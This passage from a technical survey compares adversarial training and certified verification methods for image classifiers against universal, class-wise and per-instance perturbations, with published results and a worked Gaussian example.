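Universal training reduced clean accuracy more on ImageNet. At a radius of 10, it raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image network, from 3.9% to 42.0% under a universal perturbation, but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that requires less compute reached 28.3% under attack and 48.4% on clean images.

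### A separate perturbation for each class

In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a universal perturbation doesn't harm all classes equally. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy for every class except birds. When they computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to around 10% or less in all ten.

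The method therefore keeps one perturbation $v_c$ for each class $c$. Each image in a batch receives the perturbation for its true class. The trainer then computes the gradients for the network and the perturbations together, updates the network to lower the loss and the perturbations to raise it, and clips each perturbation to the radius. A universal perturbation is the special case in which all the class-wise perturbations are equal, so the simulated attacker is at least as strong as a universal one, but no stronger than a per-instance attacker with the same radius.

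Benz and colleagues trained several networks at a radius of 8 and tested them with a single universal perturbation. The table gives their results for one wide residual network.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, universal | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96.2% | 20.2% | 81.9% | 5.4% |
| Per-instance PGD | 86.8% | 86.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
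| Universal | 94.4% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| Class-wise | 94.9% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the class-wise network lost just 0.1 points under the universal attack. On ten classes from ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 90.4% with class-wise training and 81.3% with universal training, and clean accuracy was 91.0% and 89.0%. With the smaller ResNet-18, however, class-wise training gave slightly lower clean accuracy than universal training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The improvement on CIFAR-10 may also be smaller than it looks in the table, because Benz and colleagues had to write their own version of universal training. Compared with the 91.8% that Shafahi and colleagues published, the gain under attack is 3 points instead of 5.

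Training against a stronger simulated attacker left clean accuracy as high or higher, which seems odd. Benz and colleagues attribute the better results to variety, since ten perturbations expose the network to more directions than one. They use class-wise perturbations only for training, arguing that an attacker doesn't know an input's true class when the classifier is in use. That is true of someone who puts a sticker on a camera, but a spammer knows that every email they send is spam. Benz and colleagues report no accuracy under class-wise or per-instance attacks, so their results don't show how well the networks would resist an attacker who knows the class.

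That omission also limits what the results imply about accuracy and robustness in general. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in the task they analysed, an attacker with one fixed change per class can force a trade-off between the two. The class-wise network lost only 1.3 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the proof concerns accuracy under the class-wise attack, and that accuracy could be much lower than 94.8%.

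### Groups of examples that share a perturbation

Mummadi and colleagues propose shared adversarial training, which combines features of the per-instance and universal models. It divides a batch of $d$ images into groups of $s$ and finds one perturbation for each group. Setting $s = 1$ gives ordinary per-instance training. When $s = d$, the whole batch shares one perturbation, which is close to the universal model, except that the perturbation only has to work on that batch.

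Each training step begins with a random perturbation for every group. PGD then improves the perturbations over four or five rounds. In each round, it averages the loss gradients within each group, takes a step that raises the group's average loss, and clips the result to the radius. The trainer adds each perturbation to all the images in its group and updates the network on a weighted mixture of the clean and perturbed images.

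As in Shafahi and colleagues' attack, a cap on the loss stops one image from dominating its group. Once the network gives the correct class a probability below 0.2, the attacker gains nothing more from that image. The computation is about the same for any group size, because PGD still needs one gradient per image in each round. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 and 3,840 seconds for two earlier defences that computed universal perturbations separately.

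Mummadi and colleagues measure robustness by the smallest universal perturbation they can find that makes a network misclassify 75% of test images, rather than by accuracy at a fixed radius. A higher number therefore means a more robust network. For their undefended CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 93.25%, this perturbation had an $\ell_\infty$ size of 14.9. With groups of 64, they raised the size to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1 with a clean accuracy of 89.9%.

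Per-instance training also gave strong protection, which surprised the researchers, and it beat both earlier defences. But it lost more clean accuracy than group training did for the same protection. The researchers tried many combinations of radius and weight for each group size. Among the networks that withstood universal perturbations of at least size 44, the best clean accuracy was 85.5% with per-instance training, 88.1% with groups of eight and 89.9% with groups of 64. On 200 classes from ImageNet, a per-instance network and one trained with groups of 32 both had a measured robustness of 28.9, but clean accuracy was 66.7% for the per-instance network and 70.0% for the other.

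Both findings fit the ranking of the adversary models. A network with a low per-instance loss must also have a low universal loss, but its trainer accepts trade-offs to resist combinations of changes that a universal attacker can't make. With larger groups, the simulated attacker can make fewer of these combinations. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, groups larger than 64 brought little further benefit.

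Individual figures in this comparison are rather noisy. In one series of per-instance networks, measured robustness rose from 55.8 to 93.3 and then fell to 63.8 as the training radius increased from 18 to 22 to 26. The search may have failed to find a smaller perturbation for the middle network. The advantage of large groups still appears across many settings on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet subset, it is clearest for networks with clean accuracies between 67% and 74%. The two methods are harder to separate when clean accuracy is close to the undefended network's 77.6%.

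### What universal training leaves exposed

Resistance to universal perturbations poorly predicts resistance to perturbations tailored to each image. The two universally trained networks in Shafahi and colleagues' table have almost the same accuracy under a universal perturbation, but 17.2% and 2.6% under per-instance PGD. The network with the higher figure was trained with sign updates, which make the adversary stronger during training and may therefore have given some protection against tailored attacks. Both networks are still far less robust to these attacks than the PGD-trained one.

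Per-instance attacks are less effective when the attacker doesn't have the network's parameters. The universally trained network still classified 90.0% of the images correctly when Shafahi and colleagues attacked it with per-instance changes computed on an ordinary network. Changes computed on a PGD-trained network lowered its accuracy to 70.4%. A universally trained classifier might therefore be adequate where attackers can neither see the inputs in advance nor copy the classifier closely, but it is a poor choice if its parameters are public.

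Mummadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of protection on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which the network must label every pixel. They trained one network with per-instance attacks and another with groups of five, and chose settings that made the two perform about equally well on clean images. The attacker tried to make the network output the labels of a different scene. The figures are the smallest $\ell_\infty$ changes they found that made at least 95% of the pixels match the attacker's scene.

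| Training method | Tailored to each image | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Per-instance | 11.0 | 62.5 |
| Shared, groups of five | 5.9 | 111.7 |

At equal clean performance, training with shared perturbations nearly doubled the size of the universal perturbation an attacker needed and roughly halved the size of the tailored one. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that this is because an attacker who sees the image can erase features, for instance by weakening the edges of a window, as well as add misleading patterns. A universal attacker doesn't know where the edges will be and can only add patterns. Training with shared perturbations would therefore teach the network to ignore added patterns but give it few examples of erased features.

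### Repairing a finished network

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) tries to protect networks that someone else has already trained. The paper observes that a universal perturbation tends to overwhelm the image it is added to. It treats the activations in a layer as probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low when a few units account for most of the activity. A targeted universal perturbation is meant to produce a particular wrong class. In the deep layers of the networks studied, images with such a perturbation had clearly lower entropy than clean images.

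Their method alters each clean image separately rather than computing a universal perturbation. It changes the image in small steps within the radius to lower the entropy of a late layer. It then trains the network to label both the clean and the altered images correctly, so that no small group of units can determine the output alone. The simulated changes form a product set, as in per-instance training, but the attacker inside the training loop lowers entropy instead of raising the classification loss. The repair uses at most 5% of the training data and took 19 minutes on average.

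Across seven networks, the repair reduced the share of perturbed images assigned to the attacker's chosen class from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. However, these perturbations were designed for the unrepaired networks, and the white-box attacker in this adversary model would compute new ones after the repair. When Sun and colleagues did so for six of the networks, the repair still helped a great deal, but much less than against the original perturbations. The new attack succeeded on 23.6% of images on average, and on 40.9% for the worst network. Average accuracy under attack was 48.6%, compared with about 79% on clean images for the same networks.

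Sun and colleagues also compared their method with per-instance training, averaging the results over six networks. TRADES reached 81.6% accuracy under universal perturbations but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern of strong protection with a large loss of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning with untargeted per-instance PGD did much worse, reaching 29.5% accuracy under attack and losing 16.8 points of clean accuracy, although it was limited to the same small dataset and number of attack steps as the repair method. Sun and colleagues report no results for attacks tailored to each image, so it is unknown whether their method reduces robustness to them.

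## The decision boundary each model produces

The networks compared so far differ in size, training data and test attack, so their scores don't show how the adversary model alone affects the boundary. The following example can show this because it is simple enough to solve exactly. It is a calculation made for this comparison, not a published experiment.

The example has two equally common classes, plus and minus, and 21 features. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the plus class, the first feature averages 1.5 and the other twenty average 0.2 each. In the minus class, the first averages −1.5 and the others −0.2 each. The vector $\mu$ lists the plus-class averages. The attacker may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

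A linear classifier with weights $w$ and its boundary midway between the classes gives the right answer when $y\, w \cdot x$ is positive. This score has mean $w \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$, so the clean accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The strong feature alone gives an accuracy of $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93.3%. One weak feature gives 57.9%, and the twenty weak features together give 81.4%.

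The best weights on clean data are $w = \mu$, so an ordinary classifier uses every feature. Here $w \cdot \mu = 1.5^2 + 20 \times 0.2^2 = 3.05$ and $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{3.05} = 1.746$. The clean accuracy is $\Phi(1.746)$, or 96.0%.

### Separate, class-wise and universal attacks

A per-instance attacker lowers every score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.25 \times 5.5 = 1.375$. The ordinary classifier's accuracy falls to

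$$\Phi\left(\frac{3.05 - 1.375}{1.746}\right) = \Phi(0.959) = 83.1\%.$$

The attacker subtracts 0.25 from every feature of a plus example and adds 0.25 to every feature of a minus example. This change depends only on the label, so a class-wise attacker does exactly as much damage as a per-instance one. The same is true for any two-class linear classifier.

A universal attacker has to add the same $v$ to both classes, which adds the same number, $w \cdot v$, to every $w \cdot x$. One class moves toward the boundary and the other moves away from it. The attacker's best choice is still the largest shift, which gives

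$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(0.959) + \Phi(2.534)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(83.1\% + 99.4\%) = 91.3\%.$$

The harmed class loses 12.8 points of accuracy and the other gains 3.5, so even a very large universal perturbation can't push accuracy below 50%. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, add that an attacker who may move each point either way along a single direction can fool the classifier on every point.

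At equal radius, the universal attacker is much weaker. It would need a radius of about 0.42 instead of 0.25 to bring the ordinary classifier's accuracy down to 83.1%.

### Why the per-instance defence drops the weak features

Against a per-instance attacker, the trainer wants to maximise

$$\frac{w \cdot \mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Each unit of weight on a weak feature raises the average score by 0.2 but lets the attacker lower it by 0.25, a net loss of 0.05. The best weight on all twenty weak features is therefore zero, so the classifier uses only the strong feature. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93.3%, on clean data and $\Phi(1.25)$, or 89.4%, under attack.

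*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves the general rule for linear classifiers and Gaussian classes with this covariance. The best weights come from moving every entry of $\mu$ toward zero by $\varepsilon$, or setting it to zero if it is already within $\varepsilon$ of zero. The ratio of each weak feature's weight to the strong feature's therefore shrinks gradually, from 0.13 in the ordinary classifier to 0.07 at a radius of 0.1 and zero from 0.2 onward. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) derives the same cutoff for a task with several strong and several weak features, including when one class is more common than the other.

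No classifier has a higher worst-case score against per-instance attacks than the one-feature classifier. Suppose the attacker shifts the plus examples by −0.25 in the strong feature and −0.2 in each weak one, and the minus examples by the opposite amounts. The class averages become 1.25 and −1.25 in the strong feature and zero in all the others, so the weak features carry no information. No classifier can score above $\Phi(1.25)$ on the shifted data, and the one-feature classifier reaches that score against every per-instance attack.

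This argument works because the attacker needs only one shift per class. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) generalizes it to any two balanced Gaussian classes with the same covariance, showing that the most robust classifier is the one that would be most accurate, without an attacker, on suitably shifted versions of those classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) also uses constant shifts in opposite directions to prove that linear classifiers are optimal in that setting.

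Feature dropping depends on the norm. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the ordinary classifier remains optimal for Gaussian classes like these, and it scores 93.3% at a radius of 0.25. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that its boundary stays optimal until the radius reaches half the distance between the class averages. Beyond that, no classifier does better than one that gives every input the same answer. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker in the example reaches this point at a radius of 1.5, when even the strong feature is dropped.

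### Learning the weights from data

The calculation assumes the trainer knows $\mu$. With unlimited data, per-instance training also finds the right weights. Dobriban and colleagues prove that with balanced classes, any strictly decreasing loss, such as the logistic loss, gives the same weights as counting errors directly. The classifier can't collapse to a constant answer here, as it does in the three-point example.

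With limited data, the trainer has to estimate the averages. Dobriban and colleagues show that when the loss is minus the score and the length of $w$ is capped, adversarial training applies the same shrinking rule to the sample averages. With 400 examples, each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, so the estimate for a weak feature with a true average of 0.2 has about a 16% chance of exceeding the cutoff of 0.25, in which case the feature keeps some weight.

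Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, analyze more common losses when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. If no linear classifier separates the training data by a margin large enough to withstand the attack, $\ell_\infty$ training at first improves clean accuracy. Clean accuracy then falls beyond some radius, which depends on the ratio of examples to features. In the example, robustness lowers clean accuracy from 96.0% to 93.3% for a trainer with perfect knowledge. A trainer with little data may start from a worse classifier and at first improve both clean and robust accuracy as the radius grows.

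### Why the universal defence keeps them

Give the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of $t$. Under the worst universal perturbation, the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{1.25 - t}{\sqrt{1 + 20t^2}}\right) + \Phi\left(\frac{1.75 + 9t}{\sqrt{1 + 20t^2}}\right)\right].$$

The first term is for the harmed class, where the attacker lowers each weak feature's average from 0.2 to −0.05, so the twenty together subtract $t$. In the other class, the same perturbation raises each average to 0.45, so the twenty together add $9t$. Weak features therefore help the other class much more than they hurt the harmed one. But the harmed class has more examples near the boundary, so the trainer can't ignore its losses. The best compromise is $t \approx 0.037$, a little over a quarter of the ordinary weight.

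In the table, the last column gives the attacker a shared budget, with a root-mean-square change of 0.25 over all the examples.

| Classifier | Weight of each weak feature relative to the strong one | Clean | Universal | Per-instance or class-wise | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.133 | 96.0% | 91.3% | 83.1% | 50.0% |
| Best against a universal perturbation | 0.037 | 94.8% | 93.2% | 88.4% | 65.9% |
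| Best against per-instance changes | 0 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 89.4% | 73.4% |

All three boundaries pass through the same midpoint and differ only in tilt. The per-instance defence rotates the ordinary boundary by 31 degrees, and the universal defence rotates it by 21. The universal defence is the best among those that weight the weak features equally and place the boundary at the midpoint.

The universal defence is 1.5 points more accurate than the per-instance one on clean data and half a point more accurate under a universal perturbation, but one point less accurate under per-instance attack. Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern in their networks, where training with shared perturbations kept more clean accuracy but protected less against tailored attacks. The Gaussian example suggests that this happens because the universal attacker can't make a weak feature misleading for both classes,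 so the feature is still worth using. This explanation doesn't depend on how images are structured.

### Spending a shared budget on the cheapest points

The attacker with a shared budget wants as many errors as possible, so it should flip the examples nearest the boundary and leave the rest alone. Mehrabi and colleagues calculate the cost of flipping a correctly classified example, which for an $\ell_\infty$ limit is

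$$D = \frac{y\, w \cdot x}{\|w\|_1}.$$

In the Gaussian example, $D$ is normally distributed with mean $m = w \cdot \mu / \|w\|_1$ and standard deviation $s = \|w\|_2 / \|w\|_1$. The attacker flips every example with $D$ between zero and some cutoff $r$, where $r$ is as large as the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D^2 \,;\, 0 < D < r\right] = 0.25^2 = 0.0625.$$

The left-hand side averages over all examples and counts zero for those the attacker doesn't move. If $z = (r - m)/s$ and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, it equals

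$$(m^2 + s^2)\left[\Phi(z) - \Phi\left(-\tfrac{m}{s}\right)\right] - s(m + r)\,\varphi(z) + s\,m\,\varphi\left(\tfrac{m}{s}\right).$$

For the ordinary classifier, $m = 3.05/5.5 = 0.555$ and $s = 1.746/5.5 = 0.318$. Setting $r = 0.555$ gives $0.188 - 0.140 + 0.015$, which uses almost exactly the whole budget. Since the cutoff equals the mean, half the examples lie beyond it, and the accuracy is 50.0%.

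For the classifier that uses only the strong feature, $m = 1.5$ and $s = 1$. The budget runs out at $r = 0.876$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(1.5 - 0.876)$, or 73.4%. (Mehrabi and colleagues give a formula for this kind of accuracy, but as printed it appears to count the squared budget twice, so these figures come from the integral itself.)

An example at the centre of its class is 0.555 from the ordinary boundary and 1.5 from the one-feature boundary. The ordinary classifier adds up small contributions from all 21 features, so an attacker who can change all of them needs to change each only slightly. Dropping the weak features therefore protects against both the per-instance and the shared-budget attacker, and matters more against the second.

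A per-instance attacker moves most examples without changing their predicted labels. For the ordinary classifier, moving only the examples that flip at a radius of 0.25 would take about 5% of that attacker's squared budget. A shared-budget attacker with a root-mean-square allowance of 0.058 could therefore cause as many errors as the per-instance attacker. It would cause fewer with a smaller allowance and more with a larger one.

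### When one class is rare

When the classes are equally common, every boundary in the table stays at the midpoint. Dobriban and colleagues show that this changes when one class is rarer. In their task, only one direction matters, the class averages are at 1 and −1, the plus class makes up 20% of examples, and the radius is 0.5. By their formulas, the best boundary without an attacker is at 0.69, because the trainer accepts more errors on plus examples to make fewer on the more numerous minus ones. The best boundary against a per-instance attacker is at 1.39, beyond the plus class's average.

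Moving the boundary from 0.69 to 1.39 raises accuracy under attack from 79.2% to 81.4% and lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3%. The drop in clean accuracy comes from the rare class, where it falls from 62% to 35%. More data or computing power would not avoid this trade-off, because the boundary is already the best possible for a known distribution.

Training against a universal attacker barely moves the boundary. Shifting every input by $v$ has the same effect as moving the boundary by $-v$, so the trainer only needs a position where accuracy is about the same half a unit to either side. The same kind of calculation puts that position at about 0.75, with a worst-case accuracy of 87.0%. Training against the wrong adversary model could therefore make the classifier mislabel much of a rare class in exchange for protection it doesn't need.

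### A class between two others

Class-wise and per-instance attacks are no longer equally strong once a class has boundaries on two sides. Dobriban and colleagues study three equally common classes on a line, with averages at −1, 0 and 1, variance 1 and an attack radius of 0.3. The best classifier for clean data puts its boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5. A per-instance attacker pushes each example in the middle class toward the nearer boundary, causing the classifier to mislabel 84% of them. A class-wise attacker must push them all in the same direction, which reduces the error rate to 63%.

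The alternative is to ignore the middle class and use one boundary at zero. These accuracies follow from the same set-up:

| Classifier | Clean | Universal | Class-wise | Per-instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the middle class | 58.9% | 57.8% | 50.9% | 43.9% |
| Ignores the middle class | 56.1% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

A classifier that ignores the middle class does better against a per-instance attacker than one that keeps it, but worse against universal and class-wise attackers. Dobriban and colleagues use this task to show that no shift of the class averages reproduces the per-instance problem. They report a lowest robust error of about 56%, but that is the error of the classifier that keeps the middle class. Their theorem gives 49.5% for the classifier that ignores it. Their conclusion still holds, though narrowly, because the lowest error with shifted averages is always 49.1%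 or less.

Per-instance robustness also makes the boundary change abruptly as a class's share of the data grows. A region narrower than $2\varepsilon$ contains no robustly classified examples, since the attacker can push each one out of one side or the other, and it takes space from the neighbouring classes. It is therefore better to remove such a region or make it much wider. Without an attacker, the middle class in this example gets a region once its share passes about 23%, and the region widens gradually from zero. With a per-instance attacker, the best classifier of this form has no region for the class until its share reaches about 41%, when the region immediately spans −1.37 to 1.37.

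### Curved boundaries

The limit on universal perturbations also depends on a flat boundary. Suppose a classifier on a line labels points between 0 and 2 "minus" and all other points "plus". Because the label changes at two places, a single shift can cause errors in both classes. Shifting every input 0.3 to the right makes the classifier mislabel both a plus example at −0.2 and a minus example at 1.8.

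In many dimensions, a boundary that curves around the data has the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in their 2017 analysis, scale distances so that every image is 1 unit from the boundary, and suppose that along $m$ directions shared by most images the boundary curves toward the image with curvature at least $\kappa$. They prove that a universal perturbation with a length of roughly

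$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

then changes most labels. Moving either way along such a direction leaves the image's region, so the attacker doesn't need to know which side of the boundary an image started on. A random vector drawn from the shared directions is enough. They developed this theory because the flat model, applied to deep networks, guarantees only that fairly large universal perturbations exist, which doesn't fully explain why such small ones work.

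Even two Gaussian classes can have a curved boundary between them if their covariances differ. Dobriban and colleagues cite earlier work on the extreme case, in which one class has almost no spread in some direction and nearly all its examples lie close to the best boundary for clean data. The region assigned to that class is a thin slab, so one small shift across the slab moves the whole class out of it. A universal perturbation then does nearly as much damage as a per-instance attack of the same small radius.

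In neural networks, training seems to affect how well one perturbation per class can replace per-instance perturbations. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that its class-wise perturbations pointed in much the same direction as the FGSM perturbations for individual images, as they would for a linear classifier. After adversarial training, the perturbations for individual images no longer had a common direction. A class-wise attack may therefore reasonably replace a per-instance one when testing an ordinary network, but it could make an adversarially trained network look more robust than it is.

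## Guarantees against separate and common perturbations

A certificate against per-instance changes also holds against a universal perturbation of the same radius. However, it may be too pessimistic, because it also has to account for combinations of changes that a universal attacker can't make.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a whole region of inputs through a network at once. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for each value, so it always represents the region as a box. A linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ turns a box with centre $c$ and radius $r$ into one with centre $Wc + b$ and radius $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero, and IBP applies it to both bounds.

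Suppose a network has two inputs, both 0, and an attacker may change each by up to 1. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

The wrong class's score exceeds the right one's by $h_1 + h_2 - 3$, so the answer is correct as long as this lead is negative. Each neuron ranges from −2 to 2 before the ReLU and from 0 to 2 after it. IBP therefore gives the lead an upper bound of $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ and can't prove that the answer is safe. But $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ only when $x_2 = -1$. Their sum never exceeds 2, so the true maximum lead is −1 and no attack succeeds. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with a true maximum of −0.3 and an IBP bound of 0.6.

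Certified training with IBP minimises the loss at the upper limit. In the example, the cross-entropy loss is 0.05 on the clean input and 0.31 under the worst attack, but 1.31 at the IBP limit. Training would have to cut the weights on both hidden neurons by more than a quarter to bring the upper limit below zero, although the network was already safe. This is over-regularisation, because training shrinks useful weights to reduce an error in the bound.

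The error grows quickly in deep networks. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers widened the box by a factor of 10 to 100, and these factors multiply across layers. IBP training counters this growth by switching off many neurons. On clean CIFAR-10 images, 26% of the ReLU units were active in an IBP-trained network, compared with 37% in a PGD-trained one.

Müller and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tighter bounds often make training worse because the resulting loss is harder to minimise.

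### Small boxes around an attack

Müller and colleagues propose SABR, which keeps the simple interval arithmetic but applies it to a smaller box. For each image, the trainer runs a PGD attack within the radius $\varepsilon$ and draws a box of radius $\tau = \lambda\varepsilon$ around the result, moving the centre if necessary to keep the box inside the allowed region. The trainer then minimises the IBP loss on this box. With $\lambda = 1$ the method is ordinary IBP training, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training.

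In the two-neuron example, PGD might find the worst point $(1, 0)$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the centre moves to $(0.9, 0)$, the bound on the lead is −0.8, and the loss is 0.37, much closer to the true value of 0.31.

The small box makes the loss more accurate, but the loss is no longer a proven bound. If PGD starts at $(-0.5, 0)$, both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so the search stays there. The small box around that point gives a loss of 0.05, well below the true worst case. A separate verifier therefore certifies a SABR network after training.

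That verifier has to be fairly precise. Müller and colleagues used branch and bound, which splits the proof into cases according to whether a chosen ReLU unit's input is positive or negative. As they reduced $\lambda$, the accuracy certified with IBP soon collapsed, while the accuracy certified with branch and bound rose at first.

At a radius of 2 on CIFAR-10, SABR had a clean accuracy of 79.2% and a certified accuracy of 62.8% against per-instance attacks, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for IBP. SABR's gains were much smaller at a radius of 8, where it had 52.4% and 35.1%, compared with 48.9% and 35.0% for IBP.

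*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) supports the idea that certification doesn't need IBP's level of regularisation. It measures tightness, which is close to 1 when IBP's box is almost as small as a correct box can be. Tightness reached 0.98 in networks trained at large radii. One SABR network had a tightness of 0.18, yet 57.7% of its answers were certifiable at a radius of 2.

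Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, reduce the error in another way. Their method, TAPS, uses IBP for the first part of the network, which overestimates the loss because the resulting box of intermediate values is too large. It then runs a PGD attack within that box through the remaining layers, which can underestimate the loss because the attack may miss the worst point. The two errors partly cancel. On a small network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced it by another factor of five. As with SABR, the training loss in TAPS is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

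Small boxes also help outside classification. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applied them to variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct data. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, error fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054 without an attack, but only from 0.0153 to 0.0151 in the certified worst case.

### Proofs for a common perturbation

A verifier that treats inputs separately can't use the fact that they share a perturbation. In the three-point example with a radius of 1, point A is at 0.6 (plus) and point B is at −0.6 (minus). If every input shifts by $v$, the scores for their correct answers are $0.6 + v$ and $0.6 - v$. Each score can fall to −0.4, so the verifier certifies neither point. But the two scores always average 0.6, so at least one is positive and no single shift can cause both points to be misclassified.

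RACoon, a verifier that Banerjee and Singh (2024) present in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, extends this argument to neural networks. For each input $i$, it finds a linear function $a_i + L_i \cdot v$ that never exceeds the correct answer's lead over its rivals. It then gives the inputs weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the lowest value of the weighted average is

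$$\sum_i \lambda_i a_i \;-\; \varepsilon \left\| \sum_i \lambda_i L_i \right\|_1.$$

If this is positive for some choice of weights, no allowed perturbation can cause errors on all these inputs at once. The slopes for A and B are 1 and −1, so they cancel at equal weights, leaving 0.6.

The linear functions depend on how the verifier approximates each ReLU unit. A line through zero with any slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the unit's output, so the verifier can use any slope in that range. RACoon adjusts the slopes for several inputs together, along with the weights $\lambda_i$, to maximize the expression above. An earlier verifier by Zeng and colleagues (2023) calculated the linear functions separately and used the common perturbation only afterwards.

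Checking every subset of inputs would take too long. RACoon therefore:

1. certifies whatever inputs it can separately and sets them aside;
2. selects a few of the remaining inputs that came closest to passing and tunes the bounds on small subsets of them;
3. uses an optimisation solver to limit how many of the remaining inputs one perturbation could make the network misclassify.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, RaVeN, which runs two copies of the network and bounds the difference between corresponding neurons, layer by layer. Under a universal perturbation, the inputs $x_1 + v$ and $x_2 + v$ always differ by $x_1 - x_2$, so RaVeN can start from a known difference. A linear layer turns it into another known difference. A ReLU unit can shrink the difference but not enlarge it, and if both copies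 of the unit receive negative inputs, the difference becomes zero.

Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on random sets of 10 CIFAR-10 images or 20 MNIST images and averaged the results over ten sets. The table shows the accuracy that each verifier could prove under a universal perturbation for selected networks. The CIFAR-10 radii are on the 0–255 pixel scale and the MNIST radius is on the 0–1 scale.

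| Network | Radius | Separate verification | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 3 | 21% | 26% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, small, IBP-trained | 6 | 17% | 17% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, medium, IBP-trained | 3 | 46% | 50% | 71% |
| MNIST, small, IBP-trained | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75% | 89% |

RACoon gained 6 to 25 points over separate verification on all seven CIFAR-10 networks tested. It took up to 12 seconds per set, while separate verification took less than 1.4 seconds. Some of the gain probably comes from tuning the slopes, which can also help a verifier that treats inputs separately, so these results don't isolate the benefit of modeling the perturbation as shared.

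Another example is a faulty scanner that adds the same distortion to every digit in a string of 20 zeros and ones. For one network at a perturbation radius of 0.3, verifying each digit separately could only prove that the network would misread at most 12 digits on average. RACoon lowered this bound to 3.

Later verifiers add branch and bound. According to Fukuda and colleagues, RABBit does this for universal perturbations by splitting on the sign of an individual neuron's input. Their verifier, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference between two copies of a neuron, and solved more problems than versions that split on individual neurons. But they tested it on global robustness, which requires similar inputs anywhere in a region to produce similar outputs, so it is unclear how much splitting on differences would help verify robustness to universal perturbations.

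### Perturbations that harm several inputs

CITRUS, the training method that Xu and Singh propose, tries to protect a network against common perturbations without paying for full per-instance protection. They call $u$ a $k$-common perturbation if adding it to every input makes the network misclassify at least $k$ of them. Let $C_k$ be the set of all such perturbations within the radius, and let $\kappa^*$ be the number of inputs misclassified under the universal perturbation that raises the average loss most. If

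$$\mathcal{E}(k) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{u \in C_k} L(\theta, x + u, y)\right],$$

then their Theorem 1 shows that

$$\max_{\|u\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x + u, y)\right] \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(\kappa^*) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(\kappa^* - 1) \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(1).$$

The first inequality holds because the worst universal perturbation belongs to $C_{\kappa^*}$. The others hold because any perturbation that harms three inputs also harms at least two, so the sets grow as $k$ falls.

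In every term after the first, the maximum is again taken inside the average, so the attacker may choose a different perturbation for each input, but only from the list $C_k$, which gets shorter as $k$ increases. The joint perturbation set is therefore a product set again, which makes training easier.

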